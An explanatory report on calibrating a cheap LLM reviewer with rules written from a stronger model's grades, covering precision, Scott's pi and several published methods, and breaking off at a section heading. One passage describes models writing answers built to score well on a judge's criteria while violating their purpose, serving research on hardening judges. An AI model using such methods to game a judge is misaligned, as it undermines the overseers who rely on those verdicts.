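# Using a stronger model to calibrate and write rules for a weaker automated reviewer

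## The reviewer, the grader and the rules that pass between them

An automated reviewer is a language model that checks every item of some kind, such as each code change that programmers submit or each answer that a chatbot gives, and either passes it or reports a fault. Researchers usually call such a model an LLM (large language model) judge. Because it checks every item, it has to be cheap to run, and cheaper models tend to make more mistakes. One remedy is to have a stronger model periodically grade a sample of the reviewer's verdicts, work out where they went wrong, and write the lessons into the reviewer's instructions as rules. This changes only the reviewer's prompt, the text it reads before each item, and requires no retraining.

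*LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes a judge as a function. The function takes the type of evaluation (such as scoring one item or comparing two), the criteria, the item itself and, optionally, a reference such as a known good answer. It returns a verdict, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. The correction loop changes only the criteria, so anything the stronger model detects must fit into a few lines of text that a weaker model can use.

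### The loop in five steps

The loop has three roles. The *reviewer* is a cheap model that judges every item. The *grader* is a stronger model that judges a sample of the reviewer's verdicts. The *editor* turns disagreements between the two into changes to the reviewer's instructions, and may be the same model as the grader.

1. The reviewer judges every item. Its verdict that an item has a fault is a *flag*.
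2. The grader takes a sample of these verdicts and gives each item a *reference label*, the verdict that the loop will treat as correct. If the available evidence cannot decide a case, the grader should refuse to label it. This refusal is an *abstention*, and the case drops out.
3. A script compares the two sets of verdicts and collects the disagreements: flags that the grader rejects, and faults that the reviewer passed.
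4. The editor looks for what the disagreements have in common and drafts *rules*. A rule is a written instruction that says how to judge a kind of case, and its *scope* is the set of cases to which it should apply.
5. The team runs the new prompt on labelled cases and compares it with the old one. If it does better, the rules enter the reviewer's live prompt. This is the *write-back*.

Step five needs cases that the editor has never seen, because an editor given thirty disagreements can write thirty rules that fix only those thirty. The cases used to choose between prompts can't provide the final measurement either, because the best of ten candidates on any one set scores highest partly by luck. A careful team therefore keeps three separate sets of cases: one for writing rules, one for choosing between prompts, and a *held-out set* used only for the final measurement.

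The rules are written in ordinary prose. In *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026), the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare describes its security reviewer, whose prompt includes "Theoretical risks that require unlikely preconditions" in a list headed "What NOT to Flag". Software can enforce the scope of some rules. Anthropic's *Code Review*, the manual for a commercial review service, describes instruction files that apply only to code in the same directory. Other rules define their scope in words. For example, the manual suggests requiring an integration test for every new API route, which means the reviewer has to recognise a new API route.

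Published systems fill the roles differently, and often don't use a stronger model for grading. In AutoCalibrate, an early instance of the loop from 2023, human experts supplied the labels. AutoRefine takes its labels from what later happened to each code change. For *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on training methods, people reviewed the items and a Claude Opus 4.6 agent edited a judge's prompt over about 50 revisions. The paper reports rejecting edits that produced the right score for the wrong reason.

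The results of one pass through the loop do not last because of *drift*, a change over time in the items or models that makes old rules or labels unfit. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates two cases that look the same on a dashboard. Either the product has changed, or the provider has silently updated the strong model that grades it, so the same product now gets different scores. The second case does extra damage in a write-back loop because the updated model also writes rules.

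### Why anyone would build it

For short texts, Li gives a price of $0.000195 per call to the cheap judge and $0.00156 per call to the strong one, which is eight times as much. If the cheap judge reviews all $L$ items and the strong judge reviews $S$ of them, the total cost is $0.125 + S/L$ of what it would cost to have the strong judge review everything. Having the strong judge review 5% of the items therefore brings the total to 17.5% of the full price.

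The sums are larger for code review. Cloudflare reports 131,246 review runs in 30 days at an average of $1.19 each, or about $156,000. Anthropic says its deeper service, in which several agents examine a change and a further step checks their findings, costs $15 to $25 per review on average. At that price, the same number of runs would cost between $2.0 million and $3.3 million. Grading one run in a hundred at $20 each would add about $26,000 to Cloudflare's total. These comparisons give only an order of magnitude, because the two services do different work on different code and Cloudflare already uses top-tier models for its hardest step.

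A team samples to limit cost, and it writes rules for the cheap model because that model repeats its mistakes. Aggarwal and Ghalaty (2026), in *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules*, say that coding agents make the same classes of mistakes across sessions because they have no mechanism for keeping corrections. An automated reviewer has the same problem, since each call starts from the same prompt. The loop depends on this repetition, because no rule could describe errors that fell at random over the items. When errors are concentrated, as they were in a few checklist lines of the judge in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a team knows which lines to rewrite.

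*JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a rival way to combine a cheap model with a strong one. The cheap judge returns a probability with each verdict. The system accepts confident verdicts and sends uncertain ones to a stronger judge, whose decision is final. Escalation corrects individual verdicts but doesn't improve the cheap judge, so the strong judge remains an ongoing expense. It also misses the cheap judge's confident errors. Checking a random sample of verdicts can catch those, and a rule can then correct the whole class of errors.

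### Two meanings of calibration

In this report, *calibration* means changing a reviewer's instructions, or the threshold at which it raises a flag, so that its verdicts match reference labels. *Calibrating LLM-Based Evaluator* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word this way when it searches for the scoring criteria that maximise the correlation between a model's scores and those of human experts. *AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes calibration as "fitting the prompt to labels".

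Statisticians use "calibrated" in a different sense. They call a judge calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 80% of the items it gives an 80% chance of a fault turn out to have one. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) rightly treats this "confidence calibration for individual predictions" as a separate line of research.

Either kind of calibration can exist without the other. If 6% of the items in a stream are faulty, a reviewer that gives every item a 6% chance of a fault is perfectly calibrated in its probabilities, but it is useless because it cannot tell faulty items from sound ones. A reviewer that answers only "pass" or "fail" gives no probabilities, but rules can still bring its verdicts into line with the labels.

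When a reviewer does produce a score, moving the threshold is the easiest way to calibrate it. But raising the threshold only removes the lowest-scoring flags, whatever kind of case they concern, and leaves the reviewer's ranking of the items unchanged. A rule can change that ranking by lowering the scores of one kind of case without affecting neighbouring cases.

### Three ways in which a grader can be stronger

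A "stronger" model usually means a more capable one, which gets more cases right when given the same item and instructions. It can still be unreliable. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that stronger judges are less biased than weaker ones but still biased.

A grader can also have more information than the reviewer. In AutoRefine, both are Claude Opus 4.8, and the grader's only advantage is that Shahidi and colleagues also show it the outcome, such as whether the team merged or abandoned the code change. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI gave its code reviewer more information by letting it read the whole repository and run the code. Earlier tools had mostly shown the model only the changed lines, sometimes with a little context.

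The grader can also spend more effort, by reasoning for longer, making several passes or checking each finding separately. The same model can act as the stronger grader of its own reviews if its operator raises its budget, and Trębacz and colleagues varied one reviewer's budget in this way. The categories overlap, since running a test takes more effort and also gives the grader more information.

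The difference matters because a written rule cannot convey all three advantages equally well. If the grader knows of a fault only because a hidden test failed, and nothing in the code shows it, no rule will help a reviewer that sees only the code. The reviewer should abstain or be given better inputs. An advantage in effort is easier to convey, since a rule can specify where to look, although looking uses extra tokens on every later item. A rule can convey an advantage in capability only if the reviewer can carry out an instruction that it could not have worked out for itself. A description of an experiment in which a stronger model graded the reviewer should therefore specify which advantage the grader had.

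### A worked example

Suppose the stream has 10,000 items and we know which 600 have faults. The reviewer raises 1,000 flags, and 480 are correct. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 480/1,000, or 48%. Its *recall*, the share of real faults that it flags, is 480/600, or 80%.

The grader finds that many of the false alarms are of one kind, and the editor writes a rule against them. The rule removes 200 flags, of which 180 were false alarms and 20 were correct.

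| | Before the rule | After the rule | A reviewer that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Correct flags | 480 | 460 | 0 |
| False alarms | 520 | 340 | 0 |
| Missed faults | 120 | 140 | 600 |
| Precision | 48% | 57.5% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 76.7% | 0% |
| Raw agreement with the labels | 93.6% | 95.2% | 94.0% |
| Scott's pi | 0.57 | 0.63 | −0.03 |

Whether this is an improvement depends on what the errors cost. Trębacz and colleagues weigh what a finding can save against the effort of checking it and the damage that a false alarm does. If a finding is correct with probability $p$, saves $s$ when it is correct, costs $v$ to check and does damage $d$ when it is wrong, its expected value is

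$$ps - v - (1 - p)d$$

In an invented example, a real fault caught early saves 60 minutes, checking any flag takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The average flag then saves a net 8.4 minutes before the rule and 16 minutes after it, and the total saving rises from 8,400 minutes to 12,800 even though there are fewer flags. The flags that the rule removed were right only one time in ten, and with these numbers they took more time than they saved. If catching one fault saved more than 280 minutes, as it easily could for a security hole, the same rule would do harm, and precision alone would not show the difference.

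In practice nobody knows the truth about all 10,000 items, so a team estimates precision from a graded sample, and what the estimate means depends on how the reference labels were chosen. *Trace2Eval* (2026) uses the score that human raters settle on. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) counts a review bot's suggestion as correct if developers incorporated it. The company Cursor uses a similar standard for its own bot. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao treats findings that are still unresolved when the code merges as false positives. By that standard, a correct warning counts as a false positive if a hurried developer ignores it. When the grader supplies the labels, precision is the share of the reviewer's findings that the grader considers correct. A larger sample reduces random error but not a grader's systematic error, as *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*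 (2026) points out.

### Agreement when most items are good

*Agreement* is how often two judges give the same verdict. In the example, the reviewer agrees with the labels on 480 faults and 8,880 good items, or 93.6% of all items. A reviewer that never flags anything has higher agreement, 94.0%, because it agrees on all 9,400 good items, even though it catches no faults.

Researchers therefore correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Scott's pi, one common measure, is

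$$\pi = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

where $A_o$ is the observed agreement and $A_e$ the expected one. To get $A_e$, pool the verdicts of both judges. The reviewer flags 10% of the items and the labels mark 6%, so the pooled rate is 8%. Two judges who each flagged 8% at random would agree on $0.08^2 + 0.92^2$ of the items, or 85.3%. The reviewer is 8.3 points above that, out of a possible 14.7, and its pi is 0.57. For the reviewer that never flags, chance agreement is 94.2% and pi comes out slightly below zero. Shahidi and colleagues give the corresponding figure for their own test set, in which 13 of 85 code changes failed: a judge that passes everything would score −0.08, although its raw agreement would be 85%.

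Cohen's kappa uses each judge's own flag rate instead of the pooled one. The example reviewer again scores 0.57, and the reviewer that never flags anything scores exactly zero. Krippendorff's alpha also handles more than two judges and missing verdicts. With two judges and many items, it is almost equal to Scott's pi.

None of these measures distinguishes false alarms from missed faults, so teams also need precision and recall. These measures, like precision, also change with the share of faulty items. If half the items in the test set were faulty, and the example reviewer still caught 80% of faults and wrongly flagged 5.5% of good items, its pi would rise from 0.57 to 0.74 and its precision from 48% to 94%. Teams have good reason to build such sets, because an editor needs to see plenty of faults. Shahidi and colleagues raised the share of failures to about 30% in the cases their loop learned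 from, but kept the natural share of about 15% in the cases they used to measure the result.

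## How disagreements become written rules

The editor has to turn a list of disagreements into instructions that also improve verdicts on cases nobody has graded. Most published methods draft criteria, test them against labels, then give a model the remaining mistakes and have it revise the criteria. They differ in how much information they give the editor about each mistake and in how they keep it from writing rules that are too broad.

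### Drafting criteria and revising them on errors

In AutoCalibrate (2023), Liu and colleagues had GPT-4 score texts, such as rating news summaries from 1 to 5 for fluency, and compared its scores with human experts' scores. Their starting prompt named the quality to be scored and the scale but gave no criteria. GPT-4 wrote the criteria as well as scoring the texts.

GPT-4 first reads a few texts with their expert scores and infers the criteria the experts might have used. For summaries, Liu and colleagues repeated this with sets of 4 to 12 examples and several random draws, which gives up to 60 drafts of the criteria for each quality being scored. GPT-4 then scores the expert-labelled texts under each draft, and the method keeps only the drafts whose scores correlate best with the experts'. For each of these, it collects texts on which GPT-4 and the experts strongly disagreed, shows GPT-4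 up to four of them at a time, and asks for a revision. The prompt suggests changing part of the criteria, rewording them, adding a missing point, or doing anything else that would help. The method then compares the revised drafts with the originals on the same labels and keeps the best one.

The fluency criteria originally covered vocabulary, punctuation, repetition and tone. After seeing a few mis-scored summaries, GPT-4 added that a summary should have the right genre and format, and gave a bulleted list as an example of the wrong format. The correlation with the experts' scores rose from 0.62 to 0.64.

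That figure is a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two judges rank the texts in the same order and about 0 when their rankings are unrelated. The average correlation across all four qualities rose from 0.578 to 0.638 on NewsRoom and from 0.493 to 0.529 on SummEval, both sets of news summaries. Liu and colleagues also ran the method without the revision step. Across the ten reported comparisons, about two thirds of the improvement came from using drafted criteria and about one third from revising them based on errors. Revision helped in all ten, but the published algorithm uses the same expert labels to draft, filter, revise and select criteria. Some of the gain may therefore be due to chance, which testing on held-out labels could have shown.

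### AutoRefine's editing loop

Shahidi and colleagues at Meta built a loop that starts from an existing prompt and repeats the revision step. It uses one set of labels to suggest edits and a separate set to choose between prompts.

1. Run the reviewer with the current prompt on the training split, which held 125 to 127 code changes in their experiments. Compute Scott's pi between its verdicts and the labels. If the reviewer gives a weighted score instead of a plain pass or fail, choose the passing threshold on this split too.
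2. Stop if agreement has reached a target, if no disagreements remain, or after five rounds.
3. For every disagreement, show the editor the reviewer's verdict and its reasoning next to the label and, where one exists, a written justification of the label. The editor proposes changes to the prompt. It must pair each new reason to fail a code change with a reason to pass one.
4. In a second call, apply the proposed changes to the prompt under a cap on its length. Return to step 1.
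5. Use a separate validation split to choose among the prompts from all rounds.

The third step gives the editor more information than AutoCalibrate's did, because the reviewer's reasoning helps to locate the error. A reviewer may wrongly fail one change because it misread a unit of time and another because it mistook a used function for an unused one. The two verdicts look the same in a table of results but need different rules. The justification comes from the grader, and exists only if the grader has first checked the labels and dropped those it could not explain. Shahidi and colleagues skipped that stage in the main experiment, where the labels came from running tests, so the editor had to work out what had gone wrong from the label and the reviewer's reasoning.

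Shahidi and colleagues require paired reasons to keep the reviewer from drifting towards rejecting everything. If the reviewer has passed several changes described as speeding up a program, but measurements show no real gain, an editor looking only at those cases might write "fail any performance change with weak measurements". With the pairing, the editor also has to describe strong measurements, such as a gain clearly larger than the variation between repeated runs. That description protects good changes that the first part of the rule might reject. Shahidi and colleagues report no run without the pairing, so its contribution is unknown.

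The length cap keeps the prompt from growing in every round. Dozens of disagreements can produce dozens of overlapping edits, and if the second call appended them all, the longer prompt would make every later review more expensive. The cap forces the second call to merge some edits and drop others.

The validation split keeps the labels exactly as the workflow produced them, even when the grader has filtered the training labels. This keeps the team from selecting a prompt merely because it does well on the cases that the grader could easily explain. If the edits in round four make the reviewer worse on the validation split, the team can keep the prompt from round three.

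The editor, Claude Opus 4.7, was if anything slightly weaker than the reviewer, Claude Opus 4.8, and both were frontier models. The reviewer could still learn from the loop because of the outcome labels. AutoRefine is good evidence about how editing works, but it did not test whether a cheap model can use rules written by a much stronger one.

### General-purpose prompt optimizers

AutoRefine is one of a family of methods, often called reflective prompt optimizers, in which a model reads about failures and rewrites a prompt in response. Another is TextGrad, which Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. It borrows the idea of a gradient from neural network training, but its gradients are written advice. One model call criticises an output, further calls turn the criticism into advice for each piece of text that contributed to the output, and a final call rewrites those pieces.

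GEPA (Agrawal et al., 2025) has a model read records of whole runs, including error messages, and propose a new prompt. It keeps a pool of candidate prompts, and a prompt can stay in the pool if it scores best on even one training case. This helps preserve rules for rare situations. If a rule fixes an unusual kind of fault but slightly lowers accuracy elsewhere, it would reduce the prompt's average score, and an optimizer that tracks only the average would discard it. AutoRefine edits one current prompt in sequence, so it has less protection against losing such rules.

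Shahidi and colleagues regard their optimizer as interchangeable, which seems right. A team could give the same labels to TextGrad or GEPA, but it would have to add the pairing requirement itself, because a general optimizer doesn't by default account for the two directions in which a reviewer can err.

### Finding the rule behind a mistake

When a prompt contains fifteen rules and the reviewer makes a mistake, the editor needs to know which of them to change. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, keep a record of this. Their method learns from inline comments, the remarks that a person attaches to particular passages of a draft. It writes the commenter's unstated standards down as a list of criteria, and each criterion has four parts:

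- the conditions under which it applies;
- the concern to raise, and how specific to be;
- boundaries that separate it from neighbouring criteria;
- examples, each with a passage and the comment that the person wrote.

A model receives a document, a passage and the criteria, writes a comment on the passage, and cites the criteria it followed. A second call compares this comment with the person's original comment, scores the match from 0 to 10 and explains the score. The editor receives all of this as one record. If a criterion about missing citations keeps producing comments on sentences where the person had complained about unclear wording, the editor can see this in the records and narrow the criterion. It can also add, split, merge or remove criteria. The method runs for ten rounds and uses validation data to pick a version. The citations are the model's own account of what it did, so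 they may not always identify the criterion that mattered.

In one example, the criteria for reviewing research proposals grew from five to nine. The criterion on missing citations already excluded general introductory statements. The revision also excluded cases where the only problem was unclear phrasing, and added a new criterion for them. It is hard for an editor to separate two rules this way without knowing which rule caused each error.

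Over nine tasks, the average match with the reference comments rose from 2.90 with no criteria to 4.66 with the first draft of the criteria. Ten rounds of revision raised it to 4.78 when the editor saw scores, comments and citations in separate lists, and to 4.93 when it saw each mistake together with its criteria. The difference between the two formats is small, since results on single tasks typically varied by a few tenths of a point between runs. As with AutoCalibrate, most of the gain came from having any written criteria at all. A team whose reviewer already has a careful prompt will probably see a smaller gain, like the one from revision.

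The tasks are another reason for caution. Only two of the nine, research proposals and student essays, used comments by real reviewers, and on those the full method gained 0.4 and 0.7 points over using no criteria. The average gain was about 2.4 points on the other seven, where a model had written the comments from an existing list of criteria, which makes the criteria easier to recover. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also used for every role in the main experiments. When Yoshida and colleagues had DeepSeek v4 Pro and GPT-5.4 write the comments on three of the tasks, a first draft of the criteria still helped a good deal, but revising it added less than 0.1 points on average.

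The experiments by Yoshida and colleagues also don't test whether criteria help an automated reviewer avoid false alarms, because the model is told which passages to comment on and always has to write something. They test only whether criteria help it raise the right concern.

Revision may also add criteria more readily than it removes them. Yoshida and colleagues compared the learned criteria with the original list on six tasks. The score for covering the original criteria rose from 8.07 to 9.24 out of 10, while the score for avoiding excessive or inappropriate ones fell from 7.99 to 7.80.

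### Auditing and repairing a set of rules

The methods so far start from cases and derive rules that would explain them. But a rule can explain many cases and still make a judge worse. Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) found this in *PReMISE*, where they built criteria from pairs of chatbot answers for which people had recorded a preference. A model listed the differences between the two answers in each pair, and the method merged thousands of them into about 20 criteria. Judges then used the criteria to predict people's preferences on new pairs.

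The test covered three judge models, each with two prompt formats. Five of the six combinations allow a usable comparison with a judge that had no criteria. The sixth does not, because DeepSeek-V3 often failed to follow the required output format without criteria. Averaged over those five, accuracy was 68.7% without criteria and 65.1% with the twenty newly discovered ones, even though these looked sensible and were drawn from real data.

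Roy and colleagues trace the problem to criteria on which good and bad answers differ, but the good ones don't consistently score higher. For example, the two answers in a pair often differ in length, so an extraction step that counts differences will rate length highly, but the longer answer wins only about half the time. Their first fix checks each criterion against the preference data and keeps it, unchanged, only if the preferred answer usually scores higher on it. This brought the five-way average back to 68.5%, almost exactly the judges' average without any criteria. Over all six combinations, Roy and colleagues report a rise from 65.0% to 68.6%.

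The repair did not work equally well for all three judges. The smallest, Qwen3-32B, still did worse with the repaired criteria than with no criteria, by 0.6 points in one format and 1.7 in the other. The judges were making general preference judgements, not reviewing code, and the criteria did not come from correcting a particular reviewer's errors. Still, the result is a reason for a team to compare its new prompt with one that has no added rules, as well as with last month's prompt. This check takes little effort but is easy to forget.

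Their second repair rewrites criteria, and starts from an audit. The audit asks four things about a set of criteria:

- whether each criterion is well formed, for instance whether it covers one behaviour that a judge can observe;
- whether different judges using it reach similar scores;
- whether it helps to predict what people prefer;
- whether somebody can write a bad answer that scores well on it.

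Roy and colleagues audited criteria from six methods, and none was best on all four measures. High agreement between judges did not guarantee resistance to bad answers that imitate good ones. A correction loop normally measures only agreement, so it could miss this weakness.

To test the fourth property, one model reads a criterion and writes answers meant to score highly while violating its purpose. A judge scores them, and a third model, which can't see the scores, decides whether each answer is an exploit. Under the discovered criteria, 46.4% of attempts succeeded. For each criterion, the editor then received examples of wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, correct verdicts of both kinds, borderline cases and cases on which judges were unstable. After the editor repaired the criteria, 36.0% of attempts succeeded, and agreement between judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell only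 slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. When Roy and colleagues allowed repairs that lowered agreement, the success rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488. The model that identified exploits was imperfect. Of the 42 answers that people also labelled, it called 22 exploits, and a majority of the labellers agreed on 16 of those.

The editor in this repair can make only seven kinds of edit, a restriction meant to stop it from quietly broadening a criterion. No criterion may exceed 150 words or have more than one statement of when it applies. A criterion stays unchanged unless an edit makes it harder to exploit on separate development data with an acceptable loss of agreement.

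Yoshida and colleagues favor longer criteria. Their drafting prompt requires at least one full example in every criterion and allows up to ten, whereas Roy and colleagues forbid examples tied to a topic. Yoshida and colleagues want to reproduce one set of commenters on one kind of document, where concrete precedents help, while Roy and colleagues want criteria that work across unrelated questions. A code reviewer that serves a single repository looks more like the first case, but it has to process all its rules on every change, and forty rules of 150 words each add 6,000 words to every review.

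### Kinds of rule

The edits in these papers and the ones teams write by hand mostly fall into five kinds. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of rule | What it changes | Example for a code reviewer | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper criterion | Replaces a vague standard with something observable | Instead of "flag insecure code": "flag database queries that paste in text from a user" | The reviewer misses related faults that look different |
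| Exception | Takes some cases out of an existing criterion | "Do not flag passwords that exist only in test data" | The wording covers more cases than the editor meant |
| Evidence requirement | Makes the reviewer find something before it may flag | "Name an input that would cause the crash" | The reviewer drops real faults that it can't prove, or makes the evidence up |
| Worked example | Shows a past case with the right verdict | A rejected flag, the code, and why the flag was wrong | The reviewer copies accidental features of the example |
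| Threshold | Changes how serious or certain a fault must be | "Report style problems only if they could mislead a reader" | It removes weak but correct flags along with false ones |

Roy and colleagues' seven edits fit this list fairly well. Two sharpen a criterion by splitting it into parts or replacing an abstract phrase such as "good reasoning" with steps a judge can look for. Two work as exceptions, one of which specifies when the criterion doesn't apply, while the other rules out credit for something, such as headings that add no content. A fifth is a short worked example that describes a known trick and explains why it doesn't count. The remaining two act like thresholds, because they cap the total score when an answer has a fatal flaw.

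Some reviewers, such as AutoRefine's scoring reviewer, compare scores with a numerical threshold set outside the prompt. New criteria in the prompt can shift all the scores and make the old threshold wrong, so anyone who edits the prompt should fit the threshold again.

None of these papers shows that one kind of rule generally works better than another. The nearest evidence is a comparison by Liu and colleagues, who found no significant difference between criteria that describe good and bad texts in general and criteria that spell out what earns each score from 1 to 5. The choice of rule should therefore depend on the error. A reviewer that applies the wrong definition of a fault needs a sharper criterion, while one that applies the right definition but misses a circumstance that makes the code safe needs an exception or an evidence requirement.

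### An example: three false flags about null checks

Suppose a grader rejects three flags from a code reviewer, all of which warn of a missing null check. A null value means that a variable holds nothing, and a program that uses it as if it held something will often crash. A null check is a line that tests for this first. The three flags concern the following code:

- A function reads `customer.email` without checking `customer`. Its only caller, in another file, has already turned away requests that have no customer.
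- A function reads `order.total`. The declared type of `order` does not allow null, and the compiler rejects any code that breaks this.
- A function uses `config.region`. The program checks its configuration at startup and exits if the region is missing.

All three flags are about null checks, so an editor that looks for what they have in common will write the rule "Ignore missing null checks." This rule fixes every case on the editor's list, but it also stops the reviewer from flagging code that looks up a customer in a database, finds nobody and reads the email address anyway.

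The damage may not show in the precision figure. In the earlier stream, the reviewer raises 1,000 flags, 480 of them correct, and misses 120 faults. If 50 of the flags concern null checks and 20 of those are correct, removing all 50 under the rule raises precision slightly, from 48.0% to 48.4%, because null-check flags were less accurate than the rest. Missed faults rise from 120 to 140. A team that watched only precision, or tested the rule only on the three cases that prompted it, would keep the rule.

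The flags have something more useful in common. In each case, something guarantees a value before the flagged line runs. A better rule states that condition:

> Do not flag a missing null check if the visible code guarantees a non-null value on every path to this line, through an earlier check, a compiler-enforced type, or validation at startup. Flag it if the value comes from something that can return null, such as a database lookup or an optional field, and nothing checks it before use. Name that source in the flag.

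If this version removes 27 of the 30 false alarms and 2 of the 20 correct flags, precision rises to 49.2% and missed faults rise only to 122. The rule combines an exception with an evidence requirement, and it pairs its reason not to flag with a reason to flag. This reverses the pairing in AutoRefine, where Shahidi and colleagues pair new reasons to fail with reasons to pass because they worry about a reviewer that rejects too much. A loop that learns only from rejected flags tends to make the reviewer pass too much, so each new exception here needs a statement of what the reviewer should still report.

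The editor is unlikely to find this wording if it is given only the three false flags, since "ignore missing null checks" fits all three and is shorter. It also needs some correct null-check flags. Even one, such as the database lookup, contradicts the broad rule, so the editor has to find what separates the safe cases from the dangerous ones. Roy and colleagues include correct verdicts along with errors in their packets, and a team that samples the reviewer's verdicts already has such cases.

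The better rule still may not settle the flag about `customer.email`. If the reviewer is given only the changed lines, it can't use the caller's check or trace where the customer came from. Unless the team also provides the caller's code, the rule needs a default of either flagging or passing values of unknown origin.

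## When a stronger model's grade can stand in for the truth

The narrower null-check rule was an improvement only because the grader had been right to reject the three flags. Had the flags been correct, the same procedure would have produced a rule that hides real crashes, and the reviewer's agreement with the grader would still have gone up. A team that uses a stronger model's grades as reference labels relies on an argument that it may never have written down:

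1. The grader is right more often than the reviewer.
2. Therefore, where the two disagree, the reviewer is wrong.
3. Therefore, the more closely the reviewer agrees with the grader, the more accurate it is.

Using a stronger model's grade in place of the truth often works in practice. But whether the stronger model is right more often than the weaker reviewer depends on the kind of item and on what the stronger model can see, and the two conclusions hold only on average.

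### A hundred items

Suppose the reviewer and the grader each pass or fail the same 100 items. The reviewer is wrong on 20 items and the grader on 10, including 8 that both get wrong.

| | Grader right | Grader wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer right | 78 | 2 |
| Reviewer wrong | 12 | 8 |

Comparing the two sets of verdicts turns up 14 disagreements. The reviewer is wrong in 12 of them and the grader in 2. The 8 cases where both are wrong look like agreement, because two wrong answers to a pass-or-fail question must be the same.

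If the reviewer now learns to imitate the grader perfectly, its errors fall from 20 to 10. Of those 10, 8 were there from the start and 2 are new, on items the reviewer used to get right. A team with no better source of labels should probably still accept this improvement, but the audit will then show no errors, so it can't guide further improvement.

Partly imitating the grader can make the reviewer less accurate. A rule that changes the reviewer's verdict only on the 2 disagreements where the grader is wrong raises agreement from 86% to 88% but lowers accuracy from 80% to 78%. This is plausible because the editor looks for disagreements with a common cause, and a grader's mistakes can have one too.

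Suppose the reviewer and the grader give pass-or-fail verdicts, and the reviewer is wrong on $r$ items, the grader on $g$, and both on $b$. They disagree on $r + g - 2b$ items, and the reviewer is wrong on $r - b$ of these. That is more than half whenever $r > g$, so a more accurate grader is right in most disagreements. This may not hold for every kind of code. A grader that is more accurate overall may be less accurate on database code, which matters because rules apply to particular kinds of code. The inference is weaker still for scores from 1 to 5, because the reviewer and the grader can disagree and both be wrong.

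The number of shared errors changes the audit's result, even if each judge's accuracy stays the same. In every row below, the reviewer's true accuracy is 80% and the grader's is 90%. Chance alone would produce two shared errors.

| Shared errors | Disagreements | Reviewer at fault | Reviewer's accuracy according to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26 | 18 (69%) | 74% |
| 5 | 20 | 15 (75%) | 80% |
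| 8 | 14 | 12 (86%) | 86% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 (100%) | 90% |

As the stronger model and the reviewer share more errors, each disagreement between them becomes stronger evidence that the reviewer is wrong. But the audit also finds fewer of the reviewer's errors, so the reviewer looks more accurate than it is. With independent labels for some of the cases, a team can correct the accuracy estimate for the stronger model's mistakes, but it still can't tell which unlabeled cases both models got wrong.

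### Is the stronger model right more often?

A stronger model is usually a more accurate judge than a weaker one. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports that bigger models are generally more accurate both at answering questions and at judging answers. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) offers a reason why the two abilities go together. A judge that sees a question and an answer, but no reference answer, has to solve the problem itself and compare, so its ability to solve the problem limits how accurate its verdicts can be. This explanation covers only tasks with a single right answer and no rubric or outside evidence. A code reviewer has more information to use, but it also has to work out whether a given input would crash the program.

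Having the correct answer can matter more to a grader's accuracy than being a stronger model. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026) tested this in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, using questions about solar-cell research, such as the median efficiency of one type of device. They computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records and had three models grade 4,530 answers, about a fifth of which were right. When Claude Opus 5.5 had the computed answers, its verdicts matched the truth almost perfectly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.98. Without them, its kappa fell to 0.56, and it rejected 31% of the correct answers. Qwen3-8B, a small model that ran on one consumer graphics card, reached 0.62 with the computed answers, which was higher than the far stronger Opus scored without them.

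Giving Opus up to eight retrieved passages from the literature raised its kappa only to 0.58, because a few passages can't settle a statistic that covers hundreds of papers. More relevant evidence helped more. One system under test answered questions by querying the database. When Opus saw only the question and the answer, it accepted 46.6% of that system's wrong answers. This fell to 26.0% when Opus could also read the queries and their results, which let it catch bugs such as a query that computed a mean when the question asked for a median. With the answer key, Opus accepted 0.8%. A grader that reads the same code as the reviewer is roughly like Opus without the key, while one that can run a decisive test has something like the key.

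### What a disagreement shows

*JEV-as-a-Judge* provides the most direct evidence on disagreements between a weaker and a stronger judge. It compares JEV, a cheap judge, with GPT-6 Astra, a stronger one that costs 277 times as much per judgement. Human adjudicators, working blind, reviewed 69 disputed items from JudgeBench, a benchmark of hard questions in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. They sided with GPT-6 on 57 items and with JEV on one. A team that had written rules from those disputes would rarely have trained its reviewer on one of GPT-6's mistakes.

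On JudgeBench, though, JEV trailed GPT-6 by 7 to 28 points on expert knowledge, code, mathematics and logic puzzles, where a judge has to work out the verdict. The two were within about two points on chat quality, safety and whether given evidence supports an answer, where a judge can mostly find the verdict in the text. When two judges have equal error rates, each is wrong in half of their pass-or-fail disagreements. A disagreement about whether code works is therefore much better evidence that the cheap reviewer is wrong than a disagreement about whether a reply is helpful.

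*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports a smaller test on cases where cheap judges and a human grader disagreed. GPT-5.5, at extra-high reasoning effort, regraded 40 of these cases without seeing the earlier grades. It agreed with the human on 22 and with the cheap judges on 18. A correction loop with GPT-5.5 as the grader would have counted those 18 as agreements. The human may have been wrong about some of them. The grading scale also caused some of the disagreement, because most of the proofs that the judges wrongly passed had human grades of 4 or 5, and the judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7.

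### Mistakes that models share

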